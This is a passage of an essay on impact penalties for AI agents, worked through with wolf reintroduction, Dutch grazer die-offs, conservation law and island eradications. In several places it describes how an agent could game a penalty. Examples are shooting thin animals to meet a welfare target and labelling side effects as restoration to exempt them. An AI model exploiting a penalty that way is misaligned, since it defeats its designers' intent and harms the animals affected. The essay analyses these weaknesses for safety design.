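- Ripple and colleagues attribute the recovery to large carnivores without allowing for hunters, who shoot elk from the same herd when it migrates out of the park.

Ripple has defended crown volume to IFLScience as an ecologically meaningful, three-dimensional measure of recovery, and says that willows have grown strongly across much of the area since the wolves returned. This supports the choice of measure but doesn't address the mismatched plots or the hunters. His group concedes in its paper that measuring before and after the wolves' return, in places with and without wolves, would have allowed the strongest conclusions. Its first measurements date from 2001, five years after the last release, which the group gives as a reason to think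 its estimate is conservative.

Fenced plots can't show whether wolves caused willows to recover in Yellowstone. At one site that Ripple and colleagues describe, willows averaged 68 cm outside a new fence and 85 cm inside it in 2002. By 2020 they averaged 165 cm outside and 195 cm inside. The willows outside had nearly kept up, which suggests that browsing no longer held them back much at that spot. Ripple and colleagues see this as consistent with a strong cascade. But the fence only isolates the effect of browsing, and elk may have browsed less because of wolves, hunters or the cougars that had been increasing since the 1980s. Isolating the effect of wolves would require comparing Yellowstone with a similar ecosystem that differed only in having no wolves.

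The same researchers have had a similar argument about which aspens to measure. Ripple and Beschta measured the tallest young aspens in each stand. MacNulty et al. (2024) report that this overstated regeneration by a factor of four to seven compared with a random sample. Defenders of the method replied that it was an efficient way to detect whether a cascade was happening, and accepted that typical young aspens had grown more slowly than the tallest. The two sides therefore agree on the direction of the effect but not on its size, which is needed to calculate an impact penalty.

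### How predictable is rewilding?

Yellowstone could be an unusually difficult case, and an agent might do better with evidence from many places. *Unintentional rewilding* collects 51 studies, with 158 measured responses, of introduced species that restored an extinct interaction with plants or prey, whether or not anyone meant them to. The few deliberate restorations had similar effects to the accidental ones, which suggests an agent could also learn from cases where people moved animals for other reasons. But with so few deliberate cases, even a substantial difference would have been hard to detect, and the studies covered some regions and groups of animals far better than others.

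Introduced species can also do harm even when their effects resemble those of native species. *Harms of introduced large herbivores outweigh benefits to native biodiversity* accepts evidence that introduced large herbivores affect vegetation much as native ones do, but finds that introducing them outside their native ranges has mostly harmed native species, especially on islands.

Nogués-Bravo and colleagues doubt that anyone can predict the outcome of a particular project. They argue that rewilding assumes ecologists understand food webs well enough to forecast how a new species will affect all the others. But the effects of predators vary from place to place, and some meta-analyses find strong cascades while others find weak ones. When tule elk returned to part of California, both native and invasive plants changed in complex ways that nobody had predicted. Nogués-Bravo and colleagues also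 mention that more than 70% of reintroductions fail.

Defenders of rewilding concede part of this. *Science for a wilder Anthropocene*, a review of the evidence for trophic rewilding, concludes that reintroductions can restore trophic cascades, but that poorly understood complexity in food webs may alter the effects of large animals. Selwyn and colleagues offer firmer support for rewilding, which made ecosystems more resilient to disturbance in 70% of their 305 observations. The results were weaker for drought and fire, and projects that only added or removed species, as a wolf release does, did less for biodiversity than those that also restored disturbances such as fire and grazing.

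So an agent could reasonably expect some effect in the intended direction, but it would learn little about the effect's size in its own valley, because local history matters too much. Hobbs told EcoPress (2024) that Colorado, which is now bringing back wolves, never had Yellowstone's widespread overbrowsing because hunters kept its elk in check, so the same predators have less damage to reverse there. Coverdale, Augustine and colleagues found in *Responses of African Savanna Trees to Large Herbivore Extinction and Rewilding* that some changes persisted after large herbivores returned to an African savanna, even though the animals had been absent only briefly. According to UC Santa Cruz (2025), researchers are beginning to identify the conditions under which restored predators trigger a beneficial cascade. Forecasts should improve if they succeed.

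### What the agent could know

If an agent had released the Yellowstone wolves, its penalty for changing the willows might be their growth since 2001 divided by their starting value. That penalty would be 1.09 using height and 15 using volume, although both come from the same tape measurements. Either version would also count all the growth against the agent, including any that hunters or cougars had made possible. If the willows would have reached 150 cm without wolves, the agent would have caused only 42 of the 100 cm of growth, but nobody knows whether they would have reached 150 cm or stayed at their starting height of 92 cm.

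The stepwise baseline with rollouts sets the penalty when the wolves leave their pens, so in 1995 the agent would have needed to forecast what the valley would do without them, which ecologists still can't agree on in hindsight. If the forecast turned out wrong, the method wouldn't correct the penalty later. The inaction baseline lets the designer revise the estimate each year, but the imagined valley without wolves also gets further each year from anything anyone has observed. Leaving a similar valley alone for comparison would help a good deal, at least until wolves spread into it.

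Uncertainty about the cascade can also distort the agent's decision. Suppose the designer gives the agent 1.4 points a year for an established wolf pack, with λ at 1 and the inaction baseline, in the original valley that stays the same if nobody acts. A strong cascade gives the usual deviation of 1.6. A weak one, leaving 850 elk and 14% willow, gives 1.0 + 0.15 + 0.04 = 1.19. Since 1.4 exceeds only the smaller deviation, the agent would release the wolves only if it expected them to do little for the willow.

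The agent can be much more certain of its direct effects. If it flattens willow while building a pen, it can compare the damage with the untouched willow next to it on the same afternoon. An impact penalty is therefore most accurate for small, local damage, and a designer might restrict it to such damage and exclude the cascade. The penalty would then no longer apply to the recovery the agent was asked to bring about, but it also wouldn't apply to a parasite that took eight years to reach the ranchers' dogs.

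## Is the death of prey a side effect or the method?

The designer of the invented valley would still have to decide how to treat the elk even with a perfect forecast of how many elk the wolves would kill, how many they would frighten away from the willow, and how many of the ranchers' sheep they would take. The deviation measure counts missing elk and missing sheep the same way. But the willow recovers because elk die or stay away, and killing sheep does not help it.

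### Intended effect, means and by-product

An effect can be a project's goal, a means to that goal, or a side effect. We can tell which by imagining that the effect didn't happen and that everything else stayed as close to the plan as possible.

| Effect of releasing wolves | If it didn't happen | Role |
|---|---|---|
| Willow recovers | The project would have failed | Intended effect |
| Wolves kill elk or scare them off the willow | The willow wouldn't recover | Means |
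| Wolves kill sheep outside the reserve | The willow would recover anyway | By-product |
| A bitten elk takes a week to die | The willow would recover anyway | By-product of the means |

Guard dogs can prevent the sheep deaths without changing the restoration. No precaution can do the same for the elk, because elk that wolves neither killed nor frightened would keep eating the willow. Fencing the willow would spare the elk, but it would be a different method of restoration.

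The slow death in the last row is a harder case. *Understanding rewilding*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that many prey animals suffer for a long time before they die, and that some escape with wounds that become infected. The willow would do just as well if every elk died instantly. But wolves don't kill that way, so a manager who decides to use them is also choosing the slow deaths.

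### The doctrine of double effect

Whether it matters morally if a harm is a means or a by-product is an old question in ethics. According to the doctrine of double effect, it is sometimes permissible to cause a harm as a side effect of doing good when it would be wrong to cause the same harm as a means to the same good. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doctrine of Double Effect* traces it to Thomas Aquinas, who was discussing killing in self-defence, and quotes four conditions that Joseph Mangan set out in 1949. In plainer words, they are:

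1. The act is good in itself, or at least neutral.
2. The person intends the good effect and not the bad one.
3. The bad effect is not what produces the good one.
4. The reason for allowing the bad effect is serious enough to justify it.

Plausible versions of the doctrine also require the person to keep the harm as small as possible. In the standard example, a tactical bomber attacks a military target knowing that civilians nearby will die, and a terror bomber kills the same number of civilians to break the enemy's will. The doctrine can permit the tactical bombing but not the terror bombing.

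The sheep deaths meet the first three conditions. Whether they meet the fourth depends on how many sheep die and how much the restoration is worth, and the duty to minimize harm is a reason to provide guard dogs. The elk deaths fail the third condition because they produce the recovery.

That doesn't settle whether releasing wolves is wrong. The traditional doctrine concerns grave harms such as killing a human being, and extending it to elk requires an argument. Some versions also treat a harmful means as harder to justify rather than forbidden. The encyclopedia mentions surgeons, who may amputate a limb to save a life, but the patient benefits from the operation, while a dead elk gains nothing from the willow.

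Philippa Foot's *The Problem of Abortion and the Doctrine of the Double Effect* (1967) illustrates the difference with two examples. The driver of a runaway tram steers towards one man to avoid hitting five. If the man survives by clinging to the side of the tunnel, the driver doesn't get out and kill him with a crowbar. But a judge who has an innocent man executed to calm a mob needs him dead, so if the hanging fails, the judge has to find another way to kill him.

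If the wolves in the valley couldn't catch the sheep, nobody would release more wolves, but if they couldn't catch the elk, the project would be failing and the managers would have to release more wolves or start shooting elk. By this test, the sheep's deaths are a side effect, like the death of the man on the track in the driver's case, and the elk's deaths are the method, like the death of the judge's victim.

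Foot doesn't discuss wolves, and she ultimately explains her examples by a different distinction, between the duty not to injure people and the weaker duty to help them. She also warns against treating a by-product as harmless. Merchants who knowingly sell poisonous cooking oil are murderers even though they don't need anyone to die.

### Can a manager intend only that the elk move?

A manager could object that nobody wants the elk to suffer. The plan only requires them to feed somewhere else, and the willow would recover just as well if they did so without being frightened or killed. On this view, the change in the elk's behaviour is the means, and their fear and deaths are regrettable side effects.

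It is hard to say how close a harm has to be to the means before it counts as part of the means. Philosophers call this the problem of closeness. Foot illustrates it with explorers who are trapped in a flooding cave because a fat man is stuck in its mouth, and who have a stick of dynamite. She writes that it would be ridiculous for them to argue that they intended only to blast him out of the cave and merely foresaw his death. Jonathan Bennett made the problem worse by pointing out that even the terror bomber strictly needs civilians only to seem dead until the war ends. McMahan (1994), in *Revising the Doctrine of Double Effect*, warns that the doctrine becomes "limitlessly permissive" if people intend only what is strictly necessary to their plans.

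The manager's excuse works better for some harms than for others:

- **Fear** comes before the altered behaviour and causes it, so it isn't a by-product of the elk's moving. The manager could retreat further and claim to intend only the avoidance and not the unpleasant feeling, but that is much like the explorers' argument.
- **Death** is one way of removing an elk from the willow. "Removing it" and "killing it" describe the same event here, and Foot argues that two descriptions don't make two events.
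- **Hunger** comes after the altered behaviour. Elk that hide in the woods eat worse food, and the willow doesn't need them to be underfed while they are there. This is the best candidate for a by-product.

Warren Quinn (1989), in *Actions, intentions, and consequences*, tried to avoid the problem by asking instead whether a person deliberately involves the victims in something because their involvement serves the person's purpose, and whether that involvement harms them. He calls this direct agency. The harm itself need not be useful. Harming people in this way is harder to justify because it treats them as available for someone else's purposes. Releasing wolves to act on elk would be direct agency towards the elk, including the hungry ones, but not towards the sheep.

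Fischer, Ravizza and Copp (1993), in *Quinn on Double Effect*, argue that Quinn's definition still faces the problem of closeness. In their example, Jack wants to ask Mary for a date, so he gets Sam to leave the library by lying about music at a coffeehouse. A drunk driver kills Sam on the way there. Jack involved Sam in something for his own purposes and Sam died as a result, so Quinn's definition seems to put Jack in the same class as the terror bomber. Quinn could reply that the harm must come from exactly the aspect of the involvement that served the purpose, and Jack needed Sam to be gone, not to drive. But that requirement would also exclude the terror bomber, who needed his victims only to seem dead.

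A wolf manager has a weaker excuse than Jack, because Jack couldn't have foreseen the accident and the manager knows that wolves kill elk. But Fischer and colleagues note that Quinn's definition applies only when the person violates one of the victim's moral rights, so a manager who thinks elk have no rights can accept the definition and still release the wolves.

People also don't sort effects neutrally. In experiments the encyclopedia describes, Joshua Knobe found that people are more likely to call a result intentional if they disapprove of it. A designer who asked a rancher and a conservationist to label each effect as a means or a by-product might mostly learn which effects they disliked. Imagining the effect away is a safer test because the answer depends on how the valley works.

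### Horta's argument against the ecology of fear

Ecologists use the phrase "ecology of fear" for what happens when prey change their behaviour to avoid predators. Oscar Horta (2011), in *The Ethics of the Ecology of Fear against the Nonspeciesist Paradigm*, argues against reintroducing wolves in order to create one, as people have proposed for the Scottish Highlands, where red deer damage the vegetation. His argument runs roughly as follows:

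1. Wolves harm elk and deer. They kill some, frighten the rest and drive them to poorer food, which leaves them weaker and with fewer young.
2. The harm is greater than the benefit to wolves. In Yellowstone each wolf killed about 22 elk a year. The wolves that people capture and move gain nothing, so the benefit goes only to future wolves, if being brought into existence is a benefit at all.
3. Almost nobody would accept the plan if the wolves killed, terrified and starved humans.
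4. No relevant difference justifies ignoring similar harms to elk. Intelligence and social ties can't be the reason, because some humans lack them and still matter. What makes a being matter is that it can have good and bad experiences.
5. Trees and ecosystems have no experiences, so they matter only through the animals that depend on them.
6. Nobody has shown that other animals gain enough to make up for the harm to the prey.

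Horta concludes that people shouldn't reintroduce wolves for this purpose and should instead intervene in nature to reduce animal suffering. Under his reasoning, the elk's fear would count against the project even if it were a by-product, so the argument doesn't rely on double effect.

Horta also accuses supporters of wolves of inconsistency, because sheep damage vegetation in much the same way as deer, yet people treat a wolf's killing a deer as a benefit and its killing a sheep as a loss. If the valley's sheep also ate the willow, their deaths would help it recover and would become a means of restoration rather than a side effect, but the ranchers would be just as angry.

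Horta is most cautious about the sixth premise. When wolves disappeared from parts of the United States, coyotes increased and killed more pronghorn, so bringing wolves back might spare some animals. Horta accepts that such effects could outweigh the harm wolves do, but says that nobody has studied them in enough detail. More wildlife would not necessarily be better, because many species produce hundreds or thousands of young, most of which die soon after they become able to suffer.

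### Replies

People who value wild processes reject the fifth premise. Aldo Leopold, an early advocate of this view, judged actions by whether they preserved the "integrity, stability, and beauty" of the whole community of living things. Rewilding also aims to give nonhuman life more autonomy, according to Carver and colleagues. On this view, predation is part of the project's purpose. Defending the killing this way makes it more clearly intended, so the defense doesn't help a manager who hoped to call it a by-product.

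Horta answers that hardly anyone who holds such views would kill people for the sake of an ecosystem, although people disrupt ecosystems far more than deer do. This answer works well against someone who thinks that only ecosystems matter, but less well against someone who thinks that animals matter too and that a good enough restoration can outweigh the elk's suffering. Horta himself describes the known harm to prey as a reason against reintroduction that other effects could in principle override.

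Others defend wolves for the wolves' own sake. Verfassungsblog's *A Wolf's Right to the Surface of the Earth* (2025) argues from animal rights that wolves have a right to be on Earth, that people violated this right by trying to eradicate them, and that people therefore have a duty to restore their habitats. If the goal is to benefit the wolves, the kills are still a means, because they feed the pack, but the fear that keeps elk off the willow becomes a by-product.

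A manager might also deny responsibility for what wolves do. Foot says a person can allow something either by failing to stop what is already under way or by removing an obstacle, as when someone opens a door and lets an animal out. Leaving wolves alone when they cross the mountains by themselves is the first kind of allowing, and opening the gate of a release pen looks like the second.

But the managers of Yellowstone did more than let wolves in, since they brought 31 of them from Canada. And Foot doubts that even merely allowing a harm is always an excuse. She imagines someone who decides not to feed a beggar because doctors need bodies for research, and thinks we would judge this an injury and not merely a failure to help. Managers who release wolves to reduce the number of elk likewise aim at the deaths they allow. They also can't pass the responsibility on to the wolves, which don't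 know that the killing is meant to help the willow.

The reply most relevant to animal welfare is that prey also suffer without predators. Leopold reported that after people exterminated wolves in many American states, deer multiplied until they ran out of food and then died out. Horta doubts that starvation would be worse for deer than permanent fear, partly because hungry deer have fewer young, so fewer starve.

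### The Oostvaardersplassen

The Oostvaardersplassen is a fenced reserve on reclaimed land near Amsterdam, with 3,600 hectares of marsh and 1,880 of grassland. Its managers introduced Heck cattle, konik horses and red deer in the 1980s and 1990s. In *Advies Beheer Oostvaardersplassen* (2018), a review of the reserve's policy, an external committee chaired by Pieter van Geel says the animals were originally a means to an end. They were meant to keep the grassland open so that greylag geese could feed there, and the geese would keep the marsh's reeds in check for other birds.

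The Oostvaardersplassen reserve had no wolves. Until July 2018, according to NIPV's *Grote grazers in de Oostvaardersplassen*, the managers let nature take its course and shot an animal only when they judged that it wouldn't survive the winter. They meant to spare it the last weeks of starvation.

After two mild winters the herds had reached about 5,230 animals. Then a cold spell came in February and March 2018, when most of them had used up their fat. Cornelissen, Beemster and Kuypers (2018), in *Vegetatie, vogels, grote herbivoren en recreatie in de Oostvaardersplassen*, give the official count for December to April:

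| | Animals before winter | Deaths | Share that died | Share of the dead that staff shot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red deer | 3,950 | 2,684 | 68% | 89% |
| Konik horses | 1,050 | 467 | 44% | 90% |
| Heck cattle | 230 | 75 | 33% | 88% |
| Total | 5,230 | 3,226 | 62% | 89% |

Poor condition accounted for 96% of the deaths. The winter as a whole was slightly milder than average, and staff put out 600 tonnes of hay from 1 March.

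This is evidence against Horta's hope that hunger limits births before it kills many animals. The herds had grown by about 15% in the year before the crash. But the fence made things worse. In 2010 an international committee advised connecting the reserve to other natural areas, partly so that the animals could look for food elsewhere, but the Dutch government decided against it in 2011.

Whether starvation was a side effect or the method depends on the managers' goal. If the goal was to help birds, starvation did little to achieve it. The birds needed the herds to be limited, but hunger limited them only at a size that was far too large. The herds had eaten away the shrubs and tall grass, and voles, hares and frogs had declined. People the committee consulted added that the short grass had encouraged geese to stay all year and eat the reeds that marsh birds need.

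But the official management plan of 2015 gave the grazers a value of their own as part of the ecosystem, and some of those consulted said that the grazers, originally a means, had also become an end. If the aim is a herd that regulates itself behind a fence, without predators or advance culling, then only food shortage is left to regulate it. Someone interviewed in Argus (2018) described a cycle in which the population grows while food is plentiful, until winter reserves shrink and losses rise.

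Foot's test gives a slightly different answer. When mild winters spared the animals, the managers didn't shoot others to make up the number, as the judge would have done. They had no target and weren't aiming at any particular death. But they knew their design could hold the herd down only through winter deaths, so "by-product" seems the wrong word for those deaths. The shooting was different because it changed how the animals died and hardly affected how many died.

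The Van Geel committee wrote that one could see such mass mortality as a correction by nature, but that the Dutch public didn't broadly accept it. It advised reducing the herds from about 2,260 at the end of March to 1,100 within the year. That meant moving about 180 horses elsewhere, shooting about 980 deer, including healthy ones, and removing more animals to offset new births. After that, managers were to keep the total below about 1,500.

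Not everyone thought this was kinder. The person interviewed in Argus accepted shooting animals that were about to starve but opposed killing healthy ones at random before winter. A legal critique by LAfN (2018) pointed out that an appeal court had approved the old policy as recently as April 2017.

The province adopted the new policy, and *Wetenschappelijke review beleidskader Oostvaardersplassen* (Ottburg, Lammertsma and colleagues, 2025) reports the results. The herds are down to about 1,100, managers have acted on every aspect of the animals' welfare that the policy covers, and more birds breed in the grassland, though it is too early to judge the results in the marsh. Animals still die so that the herds stay small, but people now decide which ones and when, before starvation reduces the herds.

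### What a penalty would count

Suppose an AI agent had managed the reserve that winter and been penalized for changing the number of animals relative to an inaction baseline. Staff shot about 2,870 animals, but nearly all of those would have starved by spring anyway, so the agent's penalty for shooting them would be close to zero. It would receive no penalty for leaving them to starve. If it kept some alive with hay, each survivor would increase the penalty. The committee's reduction from 2,260 animals to 1,100 would give a deviation of 0.51, although its purpose was to prevent the next mass starvation.

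In the valley, a penalty that doesn't distinguish means from side effects assigns 0.4 to the missing elk and 0.2 to the missing sheep, although the agent can prevent only the sheep deaths without weakening the restoration. So the designer may want to exempt the elk deaths as a means, much as other proposals exempt whatever follows from the goal.

Exempting the means reverses the doctrine of double effect, which treats harmful means as harder to justify than by-products. It would also give an agent that could choose its own method no reason to choose a gentle one. Wolves, contraceptive darts and a fence that cut the elk off from their winter food could all bring the herd down to 600, and the penalty for the elk would be zero in every case. Putting the elk back into the penalty wouldn't help, because a headcount doesn't measure fear or hunger, and the penalty would be 0.4 for all three methods.

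The designer would need a separate measure of how the animals are doing. For the Oostvaardersplassen, the Van Geel committee proposed that about 90% of the grazers should go into winter in moderately good or good condition and be able to survive it without extra food. The designer could penalize an agent for falling short. But if only 800 of 1,000 animals met this standard, the agent could reach 90% by improving the food supply or by shooting 112 of the thin animals. Shooting would probably be easier, so the designer would have to penalize those deaths as well, even though the managers of the real reserve shoot thin animals as an act of mercy.

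## How do conservation law and practice draw the line?

Almost every restoration kills, removes or floods something, so conservation agencies have been approving deliberate damage for decades. Their rules have to specify which changes a project must justify and what happens if it causes others. An impact penalty has to specify the same things, although the agencies' rules contain no deviation measure.

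### Exemption by purpose

The European Union's Habitats Directive of 1992 set up a network of protected sites called Natura 2000. Under Article 6(3), a project likely to affect one of these sites significantly needs an assessment against the site's conservation objectives. The article exempts projects "directly connected with or necessary to the management of the site" from this assessment. This exemption depends on the project's purpose, whereas those proposed for formal penalties depend on lists of variables or on causal links.

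The European Commission's guidance, *Managing Natura 2000 sites*, takes "management" to mean conservation management only. If a woodland plan combines conservation with commercial logging, the logging may still need an assessment. A barrage that improves the flooding of one site but stands in another may need one too. By the same reasoning, releasing wolves as part of the invented valley's management would still need an assessment for a protected site across the ridge if the wolves were likely to affect it.

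The EU's Court of Justice has kept the exemption narrow. France had exempted from assessment all work under Natura 2000 contracts, which pay landowners to help look after a site. In 2010 the Court ruled that France could not exempt all such work merely because the work was consistent with the site's conservation objectives. In a 2023 Latvian case about trees felled to maintain a forest's fire defences, the Court held that the felling could be exempt as site management only if it was among the conservation measures the authorities had already adopted for the site.

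The dispute over Białowieża, an ancient forest in Poland, shows why the Court is so strict. In 2016 the Polish environment minister raised the ten-year logging limit for one district from about 63,000 to 188,000 cubic metres. The government argued that bark beetles were killing the spruces and that felling would protect the forest. The Court rejected this argument in 2018 because the minister's decision had raised the limit without setting any conservation objectives or measures, and the site's management plan listed the removal of dying trees as a threat.

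So the exemption depends on a decision that somebody made before the project, and the backers' stated motive isn't enough to qualify. An AI agent would need the same restriction, because otherwise it could exempt almost any side effect by calling it restoration.

If a project does need an assessment, authorities may approve it only if no reasonable scientific doubt remains that it will leave the integrity of the site unharmed. This test, set by a 2004 ruling on cockle fishing in the Dutch Wadden Sea, seems very hard to meet for a trophic cascade, since ecologists still disagree about the size of Yellowstone's after thirty years.

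The Court also held, in 2018, that authorities must ignore measures meant to reduce harm when they decide whether a project needs an assessment, although they can count those measures in the assessment itself. Using guard dogs would therefore not exempt a wolf release from assessment, much as it did not lower the stepwise penalty for the release.

A project that fails the test can still go ahead under Article 6(4) if somebody publicly justifies it with imperative reasons of overriding public interest, no alternative exists, and the government compensates for the damage.

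### When one protected habitat replaces another

The directive lists more than 200 types of habitat, and restoring one can destroy another. For example, beavers can flood a hay meadow and turn it into wet alder woodland, and both habitats are listed. Whether this is damage depends on the authorities' objectives for the site. If these include the meadow, a gain in woodland doesn't simply cancel the loss of meadow.

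Even a gain in the same habitat doesn't cancel a loss. In a 2014 case about a Dutch motorway, planners expected the road to damage wet meadows on a protected site and proposed creating at least as much new meadow elsewhere on the site. The Court treated the new meadow as compensation for the harm, not as a way of avoiding it. A deviation measure based on total meadow area would have shown no harm.

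In 2005 the Court had also held that protecting a site can require managers to hold back natural developments as well as human damage. An agent that pulled up saplings to keep a protected hillside grassland open might be doing what the law requires, even though this would count as interference by the standards of the side-effects literature.

This is awkward for rewilding, because its supporters often don't want to decide in advance where each habitat will be. A project fits the directive most easily if the site's objectives already allow habitats to shift. If they don't, the project's supporters must either get the objectives changed before the animals arrive or argue that the benefits of the change outweigh the damage.

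The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2024/1991 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), better known as the Nature Restoration Regulation, adds a duty to repair ecosystems. By 2030, restoration measures must cover at least 20% of the EU's land and 20% of its seas. Where governments restore listed habitats, Article 4 requires measures that aim to improve them continuously until they are in good condition, and then to prevent significant deterioration. It excuses failures caused by force majeure, by unavoidable habitat change directly due to climate change, or by certain projects of overriding public interest.

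Not every restoration produces "continuous improvement". Clearing a conifer plantation off a bog, for example, leaves stumps and mud before the moss recovers. A temporary decline like this is probably not a breach in itself, because the duty is to put suitable measures in place, not to guarantee their results. Deliberately turning one listed habitat into another as part of a restoration probably doesn't count as deterioration under the regulation either. But the Habitats Directive still applies, so on a Natura 2000 site the original habitat would keep its protection.

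### The American exclusion for reintroductions

Under the US National Environmental Policy Act, federal agencies study the environmental effects of major actions before taking them. They can skip the full study for a "categorical exclusion", a kind of action that normally has no significant effect.

The U.S. Department of the Interior's *Existing Categorical Exclusions* (2022) lists an exclusion that the U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service may use when reintroducing native species to suitable habitat in their historic range, if "no or negligible environmental disturbances are anticipated".

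The department has since rescinded about 80% of its earlier regulations and moved most of them into a handbook, according to the U.S. Department of the Interior's *National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA)* page. It did this in July 2025 and confirmed the change in a final rule published in February 2026 (Federal Register, 2026). The exclusions survived, though Endangered Species Law and Policy's *What the Department of the Interior's Rescission of NEPA Regulations Means* notes that the department revised its own to give more guidance on what they cover. In December 2025, the federal search tool CE Explorer still listed a different Fish and Wildlife Service exclusion, for rights-of-way, with the same phrase about negligible disturbance, so the condition on reintroductions has probably survived too.

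A rule of this kind exempts only reintroductions that change little. Releasing 20 wolves in the valley might qualify if they were likely to settle there and leave the elk and willow as they were, but not if they were likely to have the effects the designer wanted. The exclusion is in effect an impact measure with a threshold close to zero, and it has the same problem with restoration as the penalties.

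Even a release that met the condition could lose the exclusion. The U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service's *What is a categorical exclusion?* explains that the Service can't use one in "extraordinary circumstances". In the U.S. Department of the Interior's 2022 list, these included highly controversial environmental effects and highly uncertain, potentially significant ones, and a wolf release would probably have both.

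Other agencies draw the line elsewhere:

- The Bureau of Land Management excludes routine additions to wildlife, such as stocking fish, as long as they introduce no new species, according to CE Explorer.
- The Navy excludes the return of native species to their historic habitat if the work involves no substantial site preparation, according to CE Explorer. It leaves out endangered and threatened species.

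The Navy's version is the most interesting for an AI agent because it depends on what people do to the site, not on what the animals do afterwards. It would allow a reintroduction that transformed a valley, as long as people didn't clear the willow to build pens. This is similar to an impact penalty that applies only to small, local damage, and neither covers anything the animals bring with them.

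An impact penalty can stop an agent from acting, but losing an exclusion under American law only requires the agency to do more work before it acts. In 1994, the Fish and Wildlife Service completed a full environmental impact statement for returning wolves to Yellowstone, after receiving about 160,000 public comments on its draft. The Service forecast that a recovered population of about 100 wolves would kill up to 1,200 wild hoofed animals a year, plus an average of 19 cattle and 68 sheep.

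The Service considered these numbers separately. It accepted the deaths of wild prey as part of having wolves. For livestock, the release rules let officials move or kill wolves that attacked farm animals, and a private fund compensated ranchers. The treatment differed because people had different claims on the animals, which a count of deaths could not show.

### Exit strategies

The International Union for Conservation of Nature (IUCN), whose members include governments and conservation groups, publishes advice that many reintroduction projects follow. Its *Guidelines for Reintroductions and Other Conservation Translocations* (2013) ask planners to assess the risk of spreading disease and the risks to the population that supplies the animals, other species at the release site, and people. For releases outside a species' native range, the guidelines advise against going ahead if much uncertainty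 remains or nobody can reliably show that the risks are low.

The 2013 guidelines also make an exit strategy part of any plan. Planners should decide beforehand which signs would show the project was failing and how long they would tolerate them. They can then stop in an orderly way if the animals don't establish themselves or the release has unacceptable consequences.

Like offsetting, an exit strategy can mean recapturing or killing the released animals, but the trigger is different. The agent with an inaction baseline removed wolves however well they were doing, whereas a manager with an exit strategy removes them only if a listed failure has happened. This works only while removal is practical, and it may no longer be practical once a growing pack has crossed into the next valley.

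In rewilding, people withdrawing from a site can also be a sign of success. IUCN (2025) launched separate guidelines for rewilding in October 2025, covering subjects that include risk assessment and adaptive management (Oppla, 2025). Adaptive management means revising a plan as results come in. Carver, Convery and colleagues (2025), in *Guidelines for rewilding*, base the initial amount of intervention on how degraded the place is, and expect people to stop intervening once they have met their objectives. They borrow the phrase "controlled decontrolling" for this gradual withdrawal.

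The two kinds of exit conflict. To be able to reverse a release, a manager has to keep watching the animals, keep traps and staff ready, and perhaps keep the population small, but a manager who wants the ecosystem to run itself gives all of that up. The continued monitoring recommended in the rewilding guidelines to inform management is a compromise. However, the guidelines are deliberately flexible and set no general limit on the harm a project may do. IUCN has not yet made them a formal policy.

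### Rats, gulls and eagles

Island eradications separate intended change from side effects more cleanly than anything else in conservation. Rats, mice, cats and rabbits that people brought to islands have wiped out many native birds, and the usual way to remove rodents is to drop poisoned bait from helicopters. Planners name the target species, aim to kill every individual, and treat every other species as "non-target". Unlike the elk, which the valley needs in smaller numbers, the rats don't have to be both reduced and protected.

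To predict non-target deaths, planners work out which animals might eat the bait, or eat something that has eaten it, and how much would kill them:

**lethal amount of bait = lethal dose per kg of body weight × body weight ÷ concentration of poison**

The standard poison, brodifacoum, stops blood from clotting. At a typical concentration of 25 mg per kg of bait, a 300 g rat reaches a lethal dose of 0.27 mg per kg after eating about 3 g. A one-kilogram gull with a lethal dose of 0.75 mg per kg would need to eat 30 g. Each gram is less dangerous to the gull, but 30 g is not much food for a gull, so the forecast depends mainly on whether gulls find the pellets attractive, which this calculation doesn't cover.

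Planners can limit the deaths of other animals by baiting in winter, when many seabirds are away, or by collecting carcasses before scavengers find them. They can also keep vulnerable native animals in captivity until the bait has broken down, as teams did with deer mice on Anacapa Island in California and flightless woodhens on Australia's Lord Howe Island. None of these precautions saves any rats, which confirms that those deaths are by-products rather than part of the method.

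They can't eliminate the risk, though, because an eradication fails if even one breeding pair survives. The team therefore has a strong reason to spread more bait than most rats would need, which is the same temptation as the shortcut through the willow flats.

Rat Island in Alaska is a well-documented case of the forecast going wrong. A team baited the island in the autumn of 2008 and removed the rats. Searchers later found more than 400 dead birds, including about 320 glaucous-winged gulls and 46 bald eagles, which was more eagles than anyone had thought lived there. The gulls had probably eaten the bait, and the eagles had eaten the gulls. The Ornithological Council reviewed the project in 2010 and found, among other things, that the crew had spread more bait than planned.

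The usual justification for such losses is that they happen once, whereas rats kill birds every year. If the poison kills 400 birds and the rats would have killed 100 a year, the eradication has saved as many birds as it killed after four years. Planners also ask whether each affected population can recover, which matters more than the total number killed. Losing 46 eagles from a large regional population is bad, but the population can recover, whereas losing the last 46 of a species found only on that island would defeat the purpose of the eradication.

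The island did recover. Kurle and colleagues (2021), in *Indirect effects of invasive rat removal result in recovery of island rocky intertidal community structure*, compared surveys of its shoreline from before the eradication with surveys made up to 11 years afterwards. More gulls and other shorebirds were eating snails and limpets, so seaweed had spread, and the shore had come to resemble those of islands that never had rats. The gulls were a non-target species in 2008, but they later helped the shore recover. A limit on gull deaths therefore also protected the intended result. The planners' two lists don't show this connection.

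### Macquarie Island

On Macquarie Island, halfway between Australia and Antarctica, managers spent thirty years solving a series of problems, and some of their solutions led to new ones. Ships had brought cats, rats and mice to the island in the 19th century, and sealers added rabbits for food. By the 1970s, well over 100,000 rabbits were stripping its tall grasses and giant herbs.

In 1978 managers began releasing the myxoma virus, which causes a deadly disease in rabbits. Rabbit numbers fell below 20,000 in the 1980s and the vegetation began to recover. But the cats had fewer rabbits to eat, so they killed more seabirds, perhaps 60,000 a year by one estimate. So managers set out to remove the cats, and killed the last one in 2000. The birds benefited, and grey petrels nested on the island again.

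By 2006 there were again more than 100,000 rabbits. That year a landslip damaged a penguin colony after heavy rain fell on slopes that rabbits had eroded. Bergstrom and colleagues (2009), in *Indirect effects of invasive species removal devastate World Heritage Island*, used satellite images to show that vegetation had changed substantially across almost 40% of the island between 2000 and 2007. They blamed the loss of the cats, which had been eating rabbits, and noted that the damage occurred even though managers were still using the virus.

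Dowding and colleagues (2009) disputed this in *Cats, rabbits, Myxoma virus, and vegetation on Macquarie Island*. Rabbits had been just as destructive in the 1970s, when cats were plentiful, so cats alone couldn't have been controlling them. They thought the virus's declining effect better explained the increase. Bergstrom's group replied that cats had still kept rabbit numbers down once the virus had reduced them enough for predation to matter.

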